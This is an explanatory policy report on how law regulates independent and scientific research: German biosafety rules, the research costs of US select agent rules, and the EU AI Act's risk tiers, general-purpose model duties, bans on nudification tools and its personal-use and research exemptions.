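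The lack of a licence is convenient for an independent researcher, but it becomes a problem when neighbours worry. In July 2026 federal agents and hazardous materials crews went to the home of an 18-year-old university graduate in Irvine, California, who was doing independent cancer research. Silva (2026) reports in *FBI swarms Irvine teen scientist's 2nd home after rental house raid* that it was the second such response that year. The family's lawyer called it a misunderstanding about legal chemicals. Robles (2026) writes in *Hazmat response tied to teen's garage lab in Irvine, California* that the July visit followed a report of a chemical smell. A university laboratory could have shown the crews its permits and telephoned its safety officer, whereas an independent researcher has to persuade them of an innocent purpose while they search the house.

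Germany regulates the facility instead. Under its Genetic Engineering Act, anyone modifying organisms must work in a laboratory with a qualified project leader and a biosafety officer. A laboratory doing the safest work needs only to notify the authorities, while more dangerous work requires a full permit. The same requirements apply to universities, companies and hobbyists. Separate laws cover dangerous pathogens. Morse traces these laws to 1900, when Germany began requiring scientists who worked with such pathogens to have suitable education and a state licence.

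In January 2017 Germany's consumer protection office warned that people who used home gene-editing kits outside such a facility could face fines of up to €50,000. The kits contained a supposedly harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*. Two months later the Bavarian authorities reported that some kits from an American supplier also contained bacteria that can cause disease. Buyers had no way of knowing this, though European health officials considered the risk to users low.

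The German system is easier to enforce because an inspector only has to show that someone modified an organism and that the site wasn't registered. But it is hard on amateurs. A teenager who makes bacteria glow green in the kitchen breaks the law, although thousands of schools elsewhere do the same experiment safely. German hobbyists can join a registered laboratory if there is one nearby, or choose experiments that don't involve genetic modification.

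### What the select agent rules cost research

The best-known attempt to measure how these rules affected science is a 2010 study by Beatrice Dias, Elizabeth Casman and two colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. For anthrax bacteria and the Ebola virus, they compared the number of papers per dollar of American research funding before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002. They did the same for *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent, to see how research costs had changed in general. They also traced who published with whom and interviewed researchers by telephone.

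CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010) gives the main figures.

| Organism | Select agent? | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Factor by which output fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacteria | Yes | 17 | 3 | 5.7 |
| Ebola virus | Yes | 14 | 6 | 2.3 |
| *Klebsiella* | No | 26 | 17 | 1.5 |

The funding behind an average anthrax paper rose from about $59,000 to $333,000. The researchers estimated that select agent research had become two to five times as expensive. But *Klebsiella* papers also became about 1.5 times as expensive, without any new security rules. If the same trend affected anthrax and Ebola research, the additional increase was about 3.7-fold for anthrax (5.7 divided by 1.5, using unrounded figures) and only 1.5-fold for Ebola.

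The same laws covered anthrax and Ebola, so the laws alone can't easily explain why anthrax papers became so much more expensive. The government also greatly increased funding for anthrax research after the letters, which more likely explains part of the gap. New laboratories take years to build and new grants take years to produce papers, so output per dollar would have fallen for a while even without regulation.

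The researchers acknowledged that they couldn't match particular grants to particular papers. Morse adds that they did not account for changes in the kind of research, such as more animal experiments in high-security laboratories, or for universities increasingly paying scientists' salaries out of grants. He has some interest in defending rules he helped create, but these are fair objections. The study is good evidence that the research became less efficient, but much weaker evidence of how much the regulations contributed.

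Several of the predicted harms did not appear. The number of papers increased, and new scientists entered the field. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show That the USA Patriot Act* reports that there was no mass exodus of American scientists and no small group of institutions came to control access to the agents. But many of the newcomers soon left, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research. International collaboration on anthrax also declined, specifically in work that didn't involve live, dangerous bacteria. Since the rules were aimed at the dangerous kind, they may have discouraged collaboration on research they hardly affected directly, although the study can't show why the partnerships ended.

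In 2004 and 2005, about 40% of select agent researchers surveyed said they had spent research money on security upgrades, and more than 20% said the rules affected their collaborations. Some researchers reportedly destroyed their microbe collections to avoid registering them, but nobody knows how many did. In a later survey, 93.4% of investigators still agreed that the government should regulate these agents, though many worried that an accidental violation could damage their careers.

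There appears to be no comparable study of the 2014 pause. The count of 21 includes only projects that NIH stopped, not proposals that scientists never wrote or students who chose another subject. It would also be difficult to isolate the effect of so few projects over three years.

### Whether the rules made anyone safer

The select agent programme is supposed to keep dangerous agents away from people who would misuse them and to reduce accidents. The funding policies are meant to prevent accidents with enhanced viruses and the spread of knowledge that could help an attacker. Nobody seems to have measured how much the programme or any of the policies reduced these risks.

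Incident reports come closest to a measurement. Between 2004 and 2010, registered laboratories sent the government 727 reports of possible thefts, losses and releases of select agents, according to Morse. None was about a theft. Officials confirmed only one loss, of a fungus that went missing during one of 3,412 shipments, and the FBI concluded that a commercial shipping facility had destroyed it.

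These figures are reassuring about registered laboratories, but there are no comparable figures from before the rules, when laboratories didn't have to report. They also leave out places like the Reedley warehouse. Attacks with biological agents were so rare before 2001 that several years without one afterwards are very little evidence that the rules prevented any.

Of the 727 reports, 639 concerned releases, a category that includes possible staff exposures and doesn't necessarily involve an infection or an escape from the building. Accidents seem to have been much more common than theft, and an experiment's purpose doesn't prevent accidents such as a leaking tube.

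Researchers have put more effort into estimating the drawbacks of biosecurity policies than their benefits. Pandora Report's *Opportunity Cost Case Studies* (2018) proposes a framework for estimating how a new policy would affect spending and research, including the country's defences against biological attack. Estimating the benefits would require some idea of how many attacks and outbreaks would have happened without the policy. The review board set up under the 2026 policy must publish its recommendations every year, which will at least show how many proposals it turns down, but only for research submitted for federal funding.

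## The EU AI Act: intended purpose, personal use and general-purpose models

Like American law on biological research, the European Union's AI Act combines several kinds of rule. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (updated October 2026), the law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. A system is the finished product built around a model, such as a chatbot. The Act also contains a true purpose rule, which exempts people who use AI in their private lives.

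### How the Act sorts systems

| Level | What puts a system there | Example | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | A practice listed in Article 5 | Reading employees' emotions at work | 2 February 2025 for most practices |
| High-risk, Annex III | An intended purpose in one of eight listed areas | Ranking job applicants | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk, Annex I | A safety role in a product that already needs an outside check | Software that controls a lift's brakes | 2 August 2028 |
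| Transparency | Talking to people or generating content | A customer service chatbot | 2 August 2026 |
| The rest | None of the above | A spam filter | Almost no duties |

The eight areas in Annex III are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democracy. A system can fall into two levels at once. For example, a chatbot that interviews job applicants is high-risk and must also tell them it is a machine.

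The Act can place the same technology in different risk levels. Software that infers emotions from faces is illegal in an office or a school, except for medical or safety reasons, but a shop may use it on customers, where it is classed as high-risk. The Act is mostly an application rule, because the level depends on the task and the setting.

The provider, who develops and supplies the system, has most of the obligations for high-risk systems. Providers must manage risks, check the quality of training data, write technical documentation, design the system so that people can oversee it, and complete a conformity assessment before release. The deployer, who uses the system, mainly has to follow the instructions, keep records and put a competent person in charge.

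### Who decides the intended purpose

Article 3(12) defines an AI system's intended purpose as the use its provider specifies in the instructions, advertising, statements and technical documentation. Officials can read all of these, and a provider can't easily hide the purpose from them because it has to tell customers what the product does in order to sell it.

But the provider writes the documents and could leave a risky use out. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, are meant to prevent this. Under the draft, a system counts as high-risk if the provider presents it as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, particularly when those uses are feasible and foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes it.

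The law firm DLA Piper (2026) disagrees with the Commission. It argues that users of tools such as ChatGPT or Microsoft Copilot define the intended purpose because they choose the specific use. The Act's wording supports the Commission, since the definition mentions only the provider. Still, the firm has a point about the consequences of the Commission's reading. Nearly every general chatbot can rank job applicants, so a provider that forgot to rule out this use could face high-risk obligations for a product people mostly use to write emails. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, no final version seems to have appeared, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

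### A chatbot that ranks job applicants

Suppose a firm with 30 employees pays for a general chatbot to help with letters. In January 2028 it advertises a warehouse job and receives 200 applications. The manager pastes them into the chatbot and asks for the ten best candidates.

Ranking applicants is on the AI Act's high-risk list. The AI Act Service Desk's *Employment*, a page on the Commission's help site for the law, gives automated job matching and ranking tools as an example. The Act exempts systems in a listed area that pose no significant risk, but the exemption doesn't cover the Commission's example of a tool that influences which candidates reach an employer. The manager reads the ten applications herself and makes the final choice, but the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that human involvement doesn't affect the classification under the draft guidelines.

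The duties of the manager's firm depend on how the chatbot company presented its product. If the company advertised it for every kind of office work, the draft guidelines would already treat the chatbot as high-risk. The company would then have the provider's duties, and the firm would have only the deployer's. The same would apply if the company's terms of service banned recruitment but its website showed a recruiter using the chatbot to sort CVs.

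If the chatbot's provider had clearly and consistently excluded recruitment, the warehouse business would be in a much worse position. Under *Article 25*, in the amended text given by the AI Act Service Desk, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties, and the original provider is no longer responsible for that system. The warehouse business would then have to document the design and training data of a chatbot it can use only through a website.

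The original provider normally has to help the firm by supplying documentation, describing known failures and giving technical access for tests, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. The firm therefore loses its right to help in much the same circumstances that make it the provider. In practice it would have to stop using the system this way, or buy a hiring tool from a company that has accepted a provider's duties.

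That may well be what the legislators wanted, and Article 25 does handle a change of purpose better than most of the older rules for drones and radios. The new duties start when the purpose changes, and the law specifies who must meet them. It is less clear whether the firm changes the chatbot's intended purpose by pasting in CVs for one afternoon, or only by adopting it as its regular method. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

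Enforcement also depends on someone noticing the violation. The rejected applicants can't see how the manager made her list. The chatbot company might find the request in its records, but if the firm had downloaded an open-weight model, nobody outside the firm would know. For a small firm, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of annual turnover, whichever is lower. With sales of €4 million, this firm risks up to €120,000. If the chatbot saves the manager €2,000 worth of time, the maximum fine outweighs the saving once the firm's chance of paying it exceeds about 1.7%. That probability is low by the standards of drone enforcement, but an authority with no complaint to follow up might still not reach it.

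### The delay to the high-risk duties

If the manager had done the same thing in December 2026, she would have had no high-risk duties, although laws on discrimination and data protection would have applied. The Annex III duties were originally due to take effect in August 2026 and the Annex I duties a year later. The EU postponed both in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly because the European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies need in order to comply. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the first standard came out only in October 2026.

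Many existing products will stay outside the rules for longer. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 will be exempt from the high-risk duties until its maker significantly changes the design, and the maker can keep selling new copies of the same version. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Some companies will probably rush to release products before the deadline, but this may matter less for AI than for lifts, because few software companies can leave a product unchanged for years.

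### Why general-purpose models needed their own chapter

The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The proposal sorted AI systems by their intended purpose, but a general-purpose model has no single purpose. Its developer may not know whether a customer will use it to build a recipe assistant or a tool for judging asylum claims.

If legislators had treated every general-purpose model as high-risk because somebody might use it for hiring, even a recipe assistant would have carried the full set of duties. If they had regulated only finished products, such as an asylum tool, they would have relied on makers who can't retrain the model or find out much about how its developer built it. Neither approach fits a danger that comes from the model's abilities, such as skill at finding software flaws, because that danger isn't tied to any of the Act's eight high-risk areas.

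The Council and Parliament instead added a chapter of duties on the models themselves, which has applied since August 2025. Developers of general-purpose models must prepare technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. (Developers of open-weight models have lighter duties unless the model poses systemic risk.)

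Developers of models with systemic risk have further duties, regardless of who uses the models or why. They must test the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The legal criterion for systemic risk is "high-impact capabilities", which the Act presumes in any model above the 10²⁵ threshold. The developer of such a model must notify the Commission and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, which partly makes up for the weaknesses of training compute as a measure.

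The warehouse firm's chatbot could therefore be subject to both sets of rules. The model's developer would have to check whether the model could help somebody attack a power grid, even if no employer used it for recruitment. The hiring system's provider would have to check whether the system ranked women unfairly, however small or weak the model inside it was.

The Act did not settle what happens when somebody modifies a model. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) reports that the Commission treats the modifier as the provider of a new model if the modification uses at least about a third as much computation as the original training. For a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 4 × 10²⁴, at least 33 times what fine-tuning typically takes. Nearly all hobbyists and most companies fall below it. So does someone who spends a small sum removing a model's safeguards,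 even though this can make the model far more dangerous.

A powerful specialised model can also fall outside both sets of rules. A model that only designs viruses probably isn't general-purpose, however much computation went into it, and designing viruses isn't one of the areas listed in Annex III.

### The exemption for personal use

The Act's definition of a deployer, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 3*, leaves out anyone using AI in a "personal non-professional activity". Article 2(10) repeats the exemption and adds the word "purely". This is a purpose rule much like the American exception for recreational drone flights. (The Act has separate exemptions for scientific research and for development before release.)

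The exemption for personal use covers only using a system, not supplying one to others. A hobbyist who runs a model at home to write adventure games has no deployer duties. If he publishes a game with an AI character that talks to players, he can become a provider under the Act's definition, even if the game is free. He would then have to make sure players know the character is an AI, unless that is obvious. A teacher who marks essays with a chatbot at home doesn't qualify for the exemption either, because she is using it for work.

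The legislators exempted personal use for reasons of privacy and convenience. Hundreds of millions of Europeans could use a chatbot privately, and no authority could or should inspect how they do it. But private use is not necessarily harmless. The legislators admit in the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 13* that using a system may affect people other than the user.

The clearest example is deepfakes, which deployers have had to disclose since August 2026. A person who makes one in a purely personal activity is not a deployer. A company that uses a fake video of a celebrity in an advertisement must therefore label it, but someone who makes the same video at home to amuse friends does not have to, even though the celebrity may object just as much.

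### The ban on nudification tools

Early in 2026 people used Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to make nude images of others without their consent. The outrage led the EU to ban AI systems that make such images, as Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) reports. The ban was not in the Commission's draft of the Omnibus. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the Council and the Parliament each added a version, and the final text is more detailed than either. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026.

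The ban covers realistic sexual or intimate images, video and audio of an identifiable person who has not explicitly consented, as well as child sexual abuse material. It does not cover cartoons, or edits that leave the person no more exposed than before. It applies to the makers of the tools and people who use them professionally, but probably not to private individuals acting for personal reasons.

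| Who | Does the ban apply? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A company that offers an app for undressing people in photographs | Yes | Making the images is the app's intended purpose |
| A company whose general chatbot readily makes them | Yes, unless it has adequate safeguards | The result is foreseeable and repeatable |
| A magazine editor who makes one of an actor for an article | Yes | The editor is a deployer |
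| A man who makes one of his adult ex-partner and keeps it | Probably not | His use is personal, so he is not a deployer |
| The same man, if he posts it on a public website | Unsettled | Publication may not be purely personal |

For makers, the ban combines a rule about intended purpose with a rule about what a system can foreseeably do. The first rule alone would have covered the undressing app but not Grok, which xAI offered as a general assistant. The European Union therefore also prohibited systems whose "design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functionalities" make such images a foreseeable and repeatable result without significant technical modification, if the maker lacks reasonable safeguards. These safeguards include filters, training the model to refuse, and ways to report abuse. A company may still develop a model that can make such images, but it may not release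 the system without adequate safeguards.

The text prohibits use only where "the deployer uses the system for the purpose of" making the material. "Deployer" has the same meaning here as elsewhere in the Act, so it excludes personal use. The legislators explain at length that a deployer breaks the law by misusing an ordinary system or getting around its safeguards, but they never extend this to private individuals. No court has yet ruled on whether the prohibition covers personal use.

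A court might decide that posting an image publicly is not a purely personal activity. Data protection law has a similar exemption, and in 2003 the Court of Justice held that it did not cover Bodil Lindqvist, a volunteer at a Swedish church who had put information about her colleagues on a public web page. That reasoning would help the victims of public posts, but not somebody whose image circulates among five people in a private chat.

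Criminal law covers part of the gap. A 2024 directive on violence against women requires EU countries to make it a crime, by June 2027, to produce a sexual deepfake without consent and make it public, if this is likely to cause serious harm. Child sexual abuse material is already illegal, even when someone makes it as a hobby. These laws apply to the act, whether the offender is a private person or a business. If someone makes a sexual deepfake of an adult but never publishes it, the victim depends on national law.

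Companies that break the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026). A day after the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). One day is far too short to judge a law, but it may take much longer to collect a fine from an anonymous site operator outside Europe. If the site's customers are private individuals, the authorities can't use the AI Act against them instead, so they would have to try to block the site.

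## The EU AI Act's exemption for scientific research

Two clauses of the AI Act exempt research, one based on purpose and the other on timing. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models, and their output, if scientific research and development was the "sole purpose" for which somebody built them and put them into service. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a system or model until it is placed on the market or put into service, even if a company is doing the work and plans to sell the result.

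Placing on the market means offering something in the EU for the first time as part of a commercial activity, for money or free of charge. Putting into service means supplying a system for its first use, including the developer's own. *Challenges in applying the EU AI act research exemptions* (Meszaros, Huys and Ioannidis, 2026) calls Article 2(6) the scientific-use exemption and Article 2(8) the development-phase exemption.

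Only the scientific-use exemption depends on purpose. The development-phase exemption depends on whether the developer has released the product, which an official can usually check from evidence such as a download page or a contract. A company can therefore spend years building a hiring tool in its own laboratory, for purely commercial reasons, before the Act imposes any duties on it.

The development-phase exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which means trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation. Such tests generally need official approval, the participants' consent and a time limit. Suppose a device in a hospital room records doctors talking to patients and sends the recordings to a laboratory, where a model produces diagnoses that no doctor sees. Meszaros and colleagues think this may still be a real-world test, because the developer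 is testing the model for its intended purpose. If the device only checked that the recordings arrived intact, the project would probably still be in its development phase.

Recital 25 of the EU AI Act explains both clauses. (Recitals, the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, aren't binding but help courts interpret its articles.) Under this recital, any other AI system that people might use for research stays subject to the law, so an ordinary chatbot doesn't become exempt when a chemist uses it to plan an experiment.

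### When research is the sole purpose

The scientific-use exemption depends on purpose at two stages, development and use, which gives four combinations. The examples are based on those of Meszaros and colleagues.

| Purpose during development | Purpose in use | Exempt? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only research | Only research | Yes | A university's system analyses cancer images in a laboratory |
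| Only research | Something else | No | Doctors start diagnosing patients with the same system |
| Something else | Only research | Unclear, but no for a bought product | The makers of a skin cancer detector give up on treating patients and keep it for research |
| Something else | Something else | No | A company sells a lung cancer detector to hospitals |

The skin cancer detector fails the literal test because its makers originally intended it for patients. Yet nobody is using it on patients, so it poses no more danger than the exempt system in the first row. Meszaros and colleagues call the literal result illogical, and it seems to protect no one. The answer would be clearer if a university bought the finished lung cancer detector purely for research, because Recital 25 keeps such products under the Act.

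Losing the exemption only makes a system subject to the Act's ordinary risk levels. A detector that its makers offer solely for studying old images may well not be high-risk.

The word "sole" is harder to apply to ordinary university work. Some public funders require a company as a partner, and many require researchers to pass on their findings to industry. A scientist can be curious about a disease and also hope that the work leads to a product. Asking about her original intention doesn't help much if she had both aims from the start or changed her mind later.

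It is also unclear how the documentation duties apply when a research system becomes a product. Recital 25 suggests that the duties begin at release. But the provider of a high-risk system has to document the system's design and training data, and a team that was exempt during development may not have kept the necessary records. In *Balancing Innovation and Regulation*, Bizzaro and Napolitano (2025) ask whether developers would have to check a trained model's compliance back to its origin, which they consider practically impossible.

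The Act doesn't define scientific research. The EU's chemicals regulation does, for its own purposes, so *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026) slightly overstates the gap when it says that no EU law defines research in its binding provisions. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a definition for the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, and Wyber expects it to influence other laws if legislators adopt it. The proposed wording allows research to also further a commercial interest. Under a definition like that, a project could have research as its sole purpose and still make money for a company.

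### Predicted and documented evasion

Liane Colonna, a law professor at Stockholm University, warned about the exemption while the Act was still a draft. She argued that modern research mixes disciplines and involves both public and private bodies, and that a law that ignores this invites regulatory arbitrage, in which people arrange their affairs to fall under the lightest rules (*The AI Act’s Research Exemption*, Aalborg University's 2023 announcement of a talk she gave). According to Gill-Pedro and Moberg (2024), in *YSEC Yearbook of Socio-Economic Constitutions 2023*, she expected private companies with private aims to work with public institutions to share in an exemption that legislators meant for the public good.

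A partnership like that need not involve a lie. The university may be doing real science while the company gets an early look at a product. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, use the legal term "avoision" for conduct somewhere between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. To count, it must comply with the letter of the AI Act, defeat its aim and be worth the money. They sort it into three tiers:

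1. Staying outside the Act altogether, for example by adding a person who nominally makes the decision and then arguing that the software isn't autonomous enough to be an AI system.
2. Fitting into an exemption, such as those for research and open-source software.
3. Getting into a category with lighter duties. Their precedent is a Chrysler car of 2001, which the company designed so that American regulators would class it as a light truck.

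Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, or add up to 17% to development costs. For a large company, the maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is at least €15 million. If a company saved the full €400,000 by falsely claiming the research exemption, the maximum fine would outweigh the saving once the chance of paying it exceeded about 2.7%. Officials who knew about the project could probably raise the chance above that level, but they are less likely to know about it because an exempt project doesn't have to register.

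Meszaros and colleagues describe cruder tricks. A developer could split a diagnostic product into three systems, get approval to test one of them in a hospital, and secretly feed the hospital's data to the other two in the laboratory. Or it could claim to be running a simulation while continually adding live data. They call these methods hypothetical and think using them would probably break the law.

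These are all predictions. Yew and colleagues found little documentation of anyone gaming the AI Act in any of the three tiers, and no confirmed abuse of the research exemption appears to have come to light since. Their precedents for exploiting a research exemption come from patent law and whaling. Several defendants in American patent cases lost after claiming to be experimenting with an invention when they were trying to make money from it, and Japan killed whales for decades under a research clause.

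The lack of cases of abuse is weak evidence that companies are behaving well. The duties for high-risk systems haven't started yet, so no company has had a reason to disguise a hiring tool as scientific research. The bans on certain practices and the duties for general-purpose models already apply, so any early abuse of the exemption is more likely to involve those.

### Companies that use their own models

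AI companies often use a model themselves before they release it. GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its public release, and companies increasingly use their best models to help develop the next ones. It is unsettled whether the Act covers this internal use. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) reviews the arguments on both sides. It was written for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour.

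A simple argument for applying the Act to a company's internal use of AI comes from the definition of putting into service, which includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". If an American company gives staff in its Dublin office an unreleased coding assistant, it has arguably put the assistant into service in the EU. The developer's location doesn't matter, and the Act may apply even if the assistant runs only in California, provided that staff in Dublin use its output.

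General-purpose models are a harder case, because their duties begin only when the developer places them on the market. The Act's definition also leaves out models that developers use for research or prototyping before then. Pistillo relies on Recital 97, which treats a model as on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. A model is of little use to staff until somebody connects it to a chat window, the company's code and other tools, so most internal use would count. But the same recital excludes purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights, and a company would certainly cite that exclusion.

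If Pistillo is right, the development-phase exemption ends when staff begin using the system for their work, which can be months before any customer sees it. The company could then remain exempt only by showing that it built and uses the system solely for scientific research. Recital 25 mentions "product-oriented" research separately, and Pistillo concludes that developing better AI products doesn't qualify as scientific research.

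To find the boundary, Pistillo borrows from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. REACH defines scientific research as experiments or analysis under controlled conditions using less than one tonne of a substance a year, and it puts developing a product or scaling up its manufacture in a separate category. He draws two tests from this, based on the scale and purpose of the work.

His examples of scientific AI research include training "model organisms", small models that researchers deliberately make deceptive or otherwise faulty to study the fault. Another is mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a model's internal calculations produce its answers. Finding ways to get more work out of the company's chips would be product research, as would developing a new training method that fixes weaknesses in its current models.

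The distinction is reasonable at the extremes but works less well in between. A discovery about how models work can improve next year's product, and the researchers may not know in advance that it will. Scale is also an awkward test, because the particle physics laboratory CERN does science on an enormous scale. *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), Apollo Research's summary of the analysis, accepts that the Commission might want to exempt AI research of comparable size.

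The AI Act could borrow one feature of REACH, whose definition of scientific research limits quantity as well as purpose. A chemist who uses fifty tonnes a year falls outside the definition, even if their only aim is knowledge. The AI Act's scientific-use exemption has no upper limit. A research institute could apparently train a model far above the 10²⁵ threshold, use it only for science and have no duties under the Act, regardless of what someone who stole the model could do with it.

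Officials may soon have to take a position on internal use. In 2026, some AI companies' tests reached other organisations' real systems. That October, Euronews described incidents at laboratories as the first enforcement test of the EU's rules (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

### Academics who publish code and models

Major machine-learning conferences encourage researchers to publish their code and models so that others can check the results. In *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices*, Wernick and Meding (2025) argue that publishing code and models can bring academics under the Act.

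Suppose a doctoral student builds a system that marks school essays and tests it on old essays in her laboratory. She is exempt at this stage. She then uploads the system to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and adds a page where visitors can paste in an essay and get a mark. If the upload places the system on the market, the development-phase exemption ends. The scientific-use exemption may not help her, because Article 2(6) mentions putting a system into service but not placing it on the market. The Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not cover high-risk systems, which include those that mark schoolwork.

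From December 2027 she could therefore have all the duties of a high-risk provider, and they would continue after the paper was published. A company has staff for this work, but a doctoral student's contract may end before the first update is due.

Lawyers disagree about almost every step in applying the exemption. Meszaros and colleagues assume that a system stays exempt if its developer places it on the market solely for research. But Pistillo quotes Hacker and colleagues, who wrote in 2023 that a public release probably doesn't have research as its only purpose.

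The student's strongest defence is that she isn't engaged in a commercial activity. The Commission's general guide to product law says that this depends on circumstances such as how regularly somebody supplies products and with what intentions. Occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists don't count as commercial under the guide. Wernick and Meding reply that the Act uses a broad idea of commercial activity, which can cover non-profit bodies and professional work. Their reply is more convincing for a large institute that releases a new model every month with a corporate sponsor than for a student who has made a single upload.

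A researcher can also do a lot to protect herself by defining her model's intended purpose carefully. Wernick and Meding advise publishing the bare model without a demonstration page, since the high-risk duties apply to systems rather than models. They also recommend stating that the model is for research only, excluding high-risk uses, and requiring anyone who downloads it to accept responsibility for using it for another purpose. They acknowledge that nobody knows how far such terms would hold up. The advice also works poorly for general-purpose models and for systems with obvious dangers.

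Wernick and Meding's most alarming claim is that even studying a practice the Act bans might create liability when the work is done inside a university. One of their examples of research in this area is a 2021 paper by Michal Kosinski, who found that facial recognition could predict people's political orientation from photographs. Their claim seems to go too far, because both research clauses exempt the research they cover from the whole Act, including the bans. A public website that guessed visitors' politics from their faces would be much riskier. Whether a state university could be fined depends on its country's law.

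In 2026 the machine-learning conference ICML accepted a position paper with the same message, *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*. Its abstract repeats much of Wernick and Meding's wording, so it is probably a later version of their work and shouldn't count as independent support. The paper puts more emphasis on the conflict with conference practice, where researchers lose an exemption by following their field's norms.

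### Is there a chilling effect yet?

No survey appears to have measured how many researchers have withheld a model, dropped a project or moved one out of Europe because of the Act. The academics in this debate mostly describe what might happen to them, unlike the professors who complained about American drone rules in 2014.

Bizzaro and Napolitano predict "compliance-driven research", in which scientists choose safe topics over important ones, and expect small centres without legal staff to suffer most, but they offer no data. In *The AI Act and its impact on Large Language Models*, Kamocki, Blochowiak and colleagues write that even though the Act exempts purely scientific systems, it has far-reaching consequences for CLARIN, a European network that shares language data and tools among researchers. These are informed opinions from people who would have to do the compliance paperwork.

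The advice universities give their staff is somewhat better evidence, since researchers may act on it. The University of Girona in Spain tells its staff that applied research is subject to the Act when its results are meant for transfer to society or for sale, because the purpose is then not only scientific. It adds that tools still in development are exempt. A cautious researcher could easily remember only the warning, although nobody has shown that anyone in Girona gave up a project because of it.

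A survey today would in any case measure mostly worry, because the high-risk duties are still a year away.

The Commission could settle many of these questions without changing the law. Interoperable Europe, a Commission website, reports that people have asked for more detail on how the research exemptions work in practice. According to EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, which reproduces a Commission text, the requests concern Articles 2(6) and 2(8), especially for pre-clinical research and product development. No guidelines devoted to the exemptions seem to have appeared. A page of worked examples, including the student's upload, would probably help more academics than a new definition of science.

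### How a court tested Japan's research whaling

Judges can examine a claimed research purpose without establishing anyone's private motives. The best-known example is *Whaling in the Antarctic*, which the International Court of Justice decided in March 2014. Countries in the International Whaling Commission had stopped commercial whaling in the 1980s, but their 1946 treaty let each government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". Japan issued these permits every year and sold the meat. Australia sued Japan over JARPA II, a programme in the Antarctic that had begun in 2005.

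The Court asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated scientific objectives. It did not define scientific research or try to discover what Japanese officials privately wanted. It accepted that a government may have several motives and that selling the meat did not by itself disprove a scientific purpose. By twelve votes to four, the judges found that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research, even though much of the activity could broadly be called scientific.

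They looked at features of the programme that outsiders could check. Most have a fairly direct equivalent in an AI project.

| Feature | What the Court found | What an authority could ask about an AI project |
|---|---|---|
| Less harmful methods | Little sign that Japan had seriously considered doing more of the work without killing whales | Would old, anonymised or invented data have been enough? |
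| Scale | A target of about 850 minke whales a year, roughly double that of the previous programme, without a clear justification | Why does the study need this many people, or this large a model? |
| Plan and practice | About 3,600 minke whales, 18 fin whales and no humpbacks in total, against yearly targets of 850, 50 and 50 | Did the team change its plan when the data fell short? |
| Duration | No end date | When does the project end, and what result would end it sooner? |
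| Results | Two peer-reviewed papers, using data from nine whales | Has the team published its methods and findings, including failures? |
| Cooperation | Little work with other research institutions | Can independent scientists check the system? |

Japan's failure to catch its target number of whales was especially damaging to its case. It had said its scientific questions required that many, but when the fleet caught far fewer, partly because protesters obstructed it, Japan left both the targets and the questions unchanged. This made the judges doubt that the original numbers had been necessary.

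Suppose that in 2028 a company and a university collect 90,000 job applications from employers and rank them with a new system. The employers never see the rankings, and the company and university say they are studying whether automated hiring treats women unfairly. A regulator suspects the company is testing a future product and has used the university to avoid the rules on real-world tests.

The authority could first compare the number of applications collected with the number the study needs. If the system selects 10% of men and 12% of women, researchers need about 3,800 applicants of each sex, or 7,700 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level. The partners collected nearly twelve times that total. They may have had a good reason, such as a plan to compare small ethnic groups or many occupations, but genuine researchers would normally have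 recorded it before the collection began. The authority could also ask why invented applications wouldn't have been enough, and whether the university may publish a result that embarrasses the company. If the contract gives the company a veto over publication and exclusive rights to the system, the scientific purpose looks much less credible.

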